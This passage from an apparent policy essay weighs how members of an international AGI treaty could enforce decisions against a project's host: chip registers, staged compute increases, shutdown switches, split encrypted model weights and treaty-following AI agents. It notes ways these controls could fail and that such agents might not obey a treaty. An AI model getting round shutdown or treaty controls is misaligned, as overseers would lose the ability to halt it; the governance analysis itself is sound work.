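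Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have 120 days to find these chips and move them to declared facilities. If members dismantled this system when they lifted the ban, rebuilding it would take months, in which time a new data centre could be ready. Members should therefore keep the chip registers and inspections running after exclusivity ends, even if nobody expects to need them.

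Opening in stages would also help, because a mistake at the first stage would involve weaker systems and inspectors might discover it before the next. Three tenfold increases would raise the computing limit from the 10²⁴ calculations in the draft by Scher and colleagues to the 10²⁷ in Forethought's. If each increase needed a separate finding and vote, however, the chance of at least one wrongful approval would be about 17 per cent on the earlier invented figures, compared with 6 per cent for a single vote. The benefit of stages also depends on the danger growing gradually, which nobody can guarantee.

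### Enforcing the result against the project

A decision to lift the ban would be partly self-enforcing, because once it took effect, other members could stop prosecuting developers in their own countries without the project's help. Other decisions, such as requiring the project to share a model, stop a training run or shut down, would depend on its cooperation.

The ozone treaty relies on trade restrictions and on what a state would lose by leaving, which are weak tools against a project that holds the strongest AI. Finke assumes that reputation would be great powers' main reason to comply with an AI agreement, and notes that reputation matters most to states that still gain from trade. A host whose AI could replace much of what it imported might care little about sanctions.

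Forethought's proposal includes some technical means of enforcement. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project after it develops AGI, but members could also use them against any host that ignored a vote.

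A host country could disconnect a shutdown switch in a building on its own territory, and encryption offers limited protection because a model has to be decrypted somewhere before anyone can run it. If any leader could use the switch alone, one government could sabotage the project, but requiring broad agreement could make a shutdown too slow. Shutting the project down also would not give anyone else the knowledge or the chips to build a safe system.

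*Treaty-Following AI*, an Institute for Law & AI article, suggests another safeguard, in which governments would deploy AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. If the project's agents worked this way, its directors could not use them to hide a training run or attack a lawful competitor. The article calls this commitment "self-executing" because it would not depend on someone punishing a violation later.

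If members relied on AI agents trained to follow the treaty, they would have to trust the systems they were trying to restrain. A panel that could not establish whether a model was safe could hardly be certain that the model would obey a treaty. The agents would also have to recognise that a vote was valid and had changed the project's legal duties, which a host might dispute. A determined host could also train another model without the restriction. Treaty-following agents might help prevent small or hasty violations, but members should not make them the only safeguard.

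Members would have the most leverage before the project became much stronger than anything they could build or defend against. They could require proof that the switches worked before each major increase in the project's computing power, and test the switches by regularly shutting down one site at a time. They could also place enough computers and trained staff in non-host countries for another group to take over the safety research. If the hosts refused these arrangements at the start, the other members would have good reason to doubt that the hosts would later accept a vote to end exclusivity.
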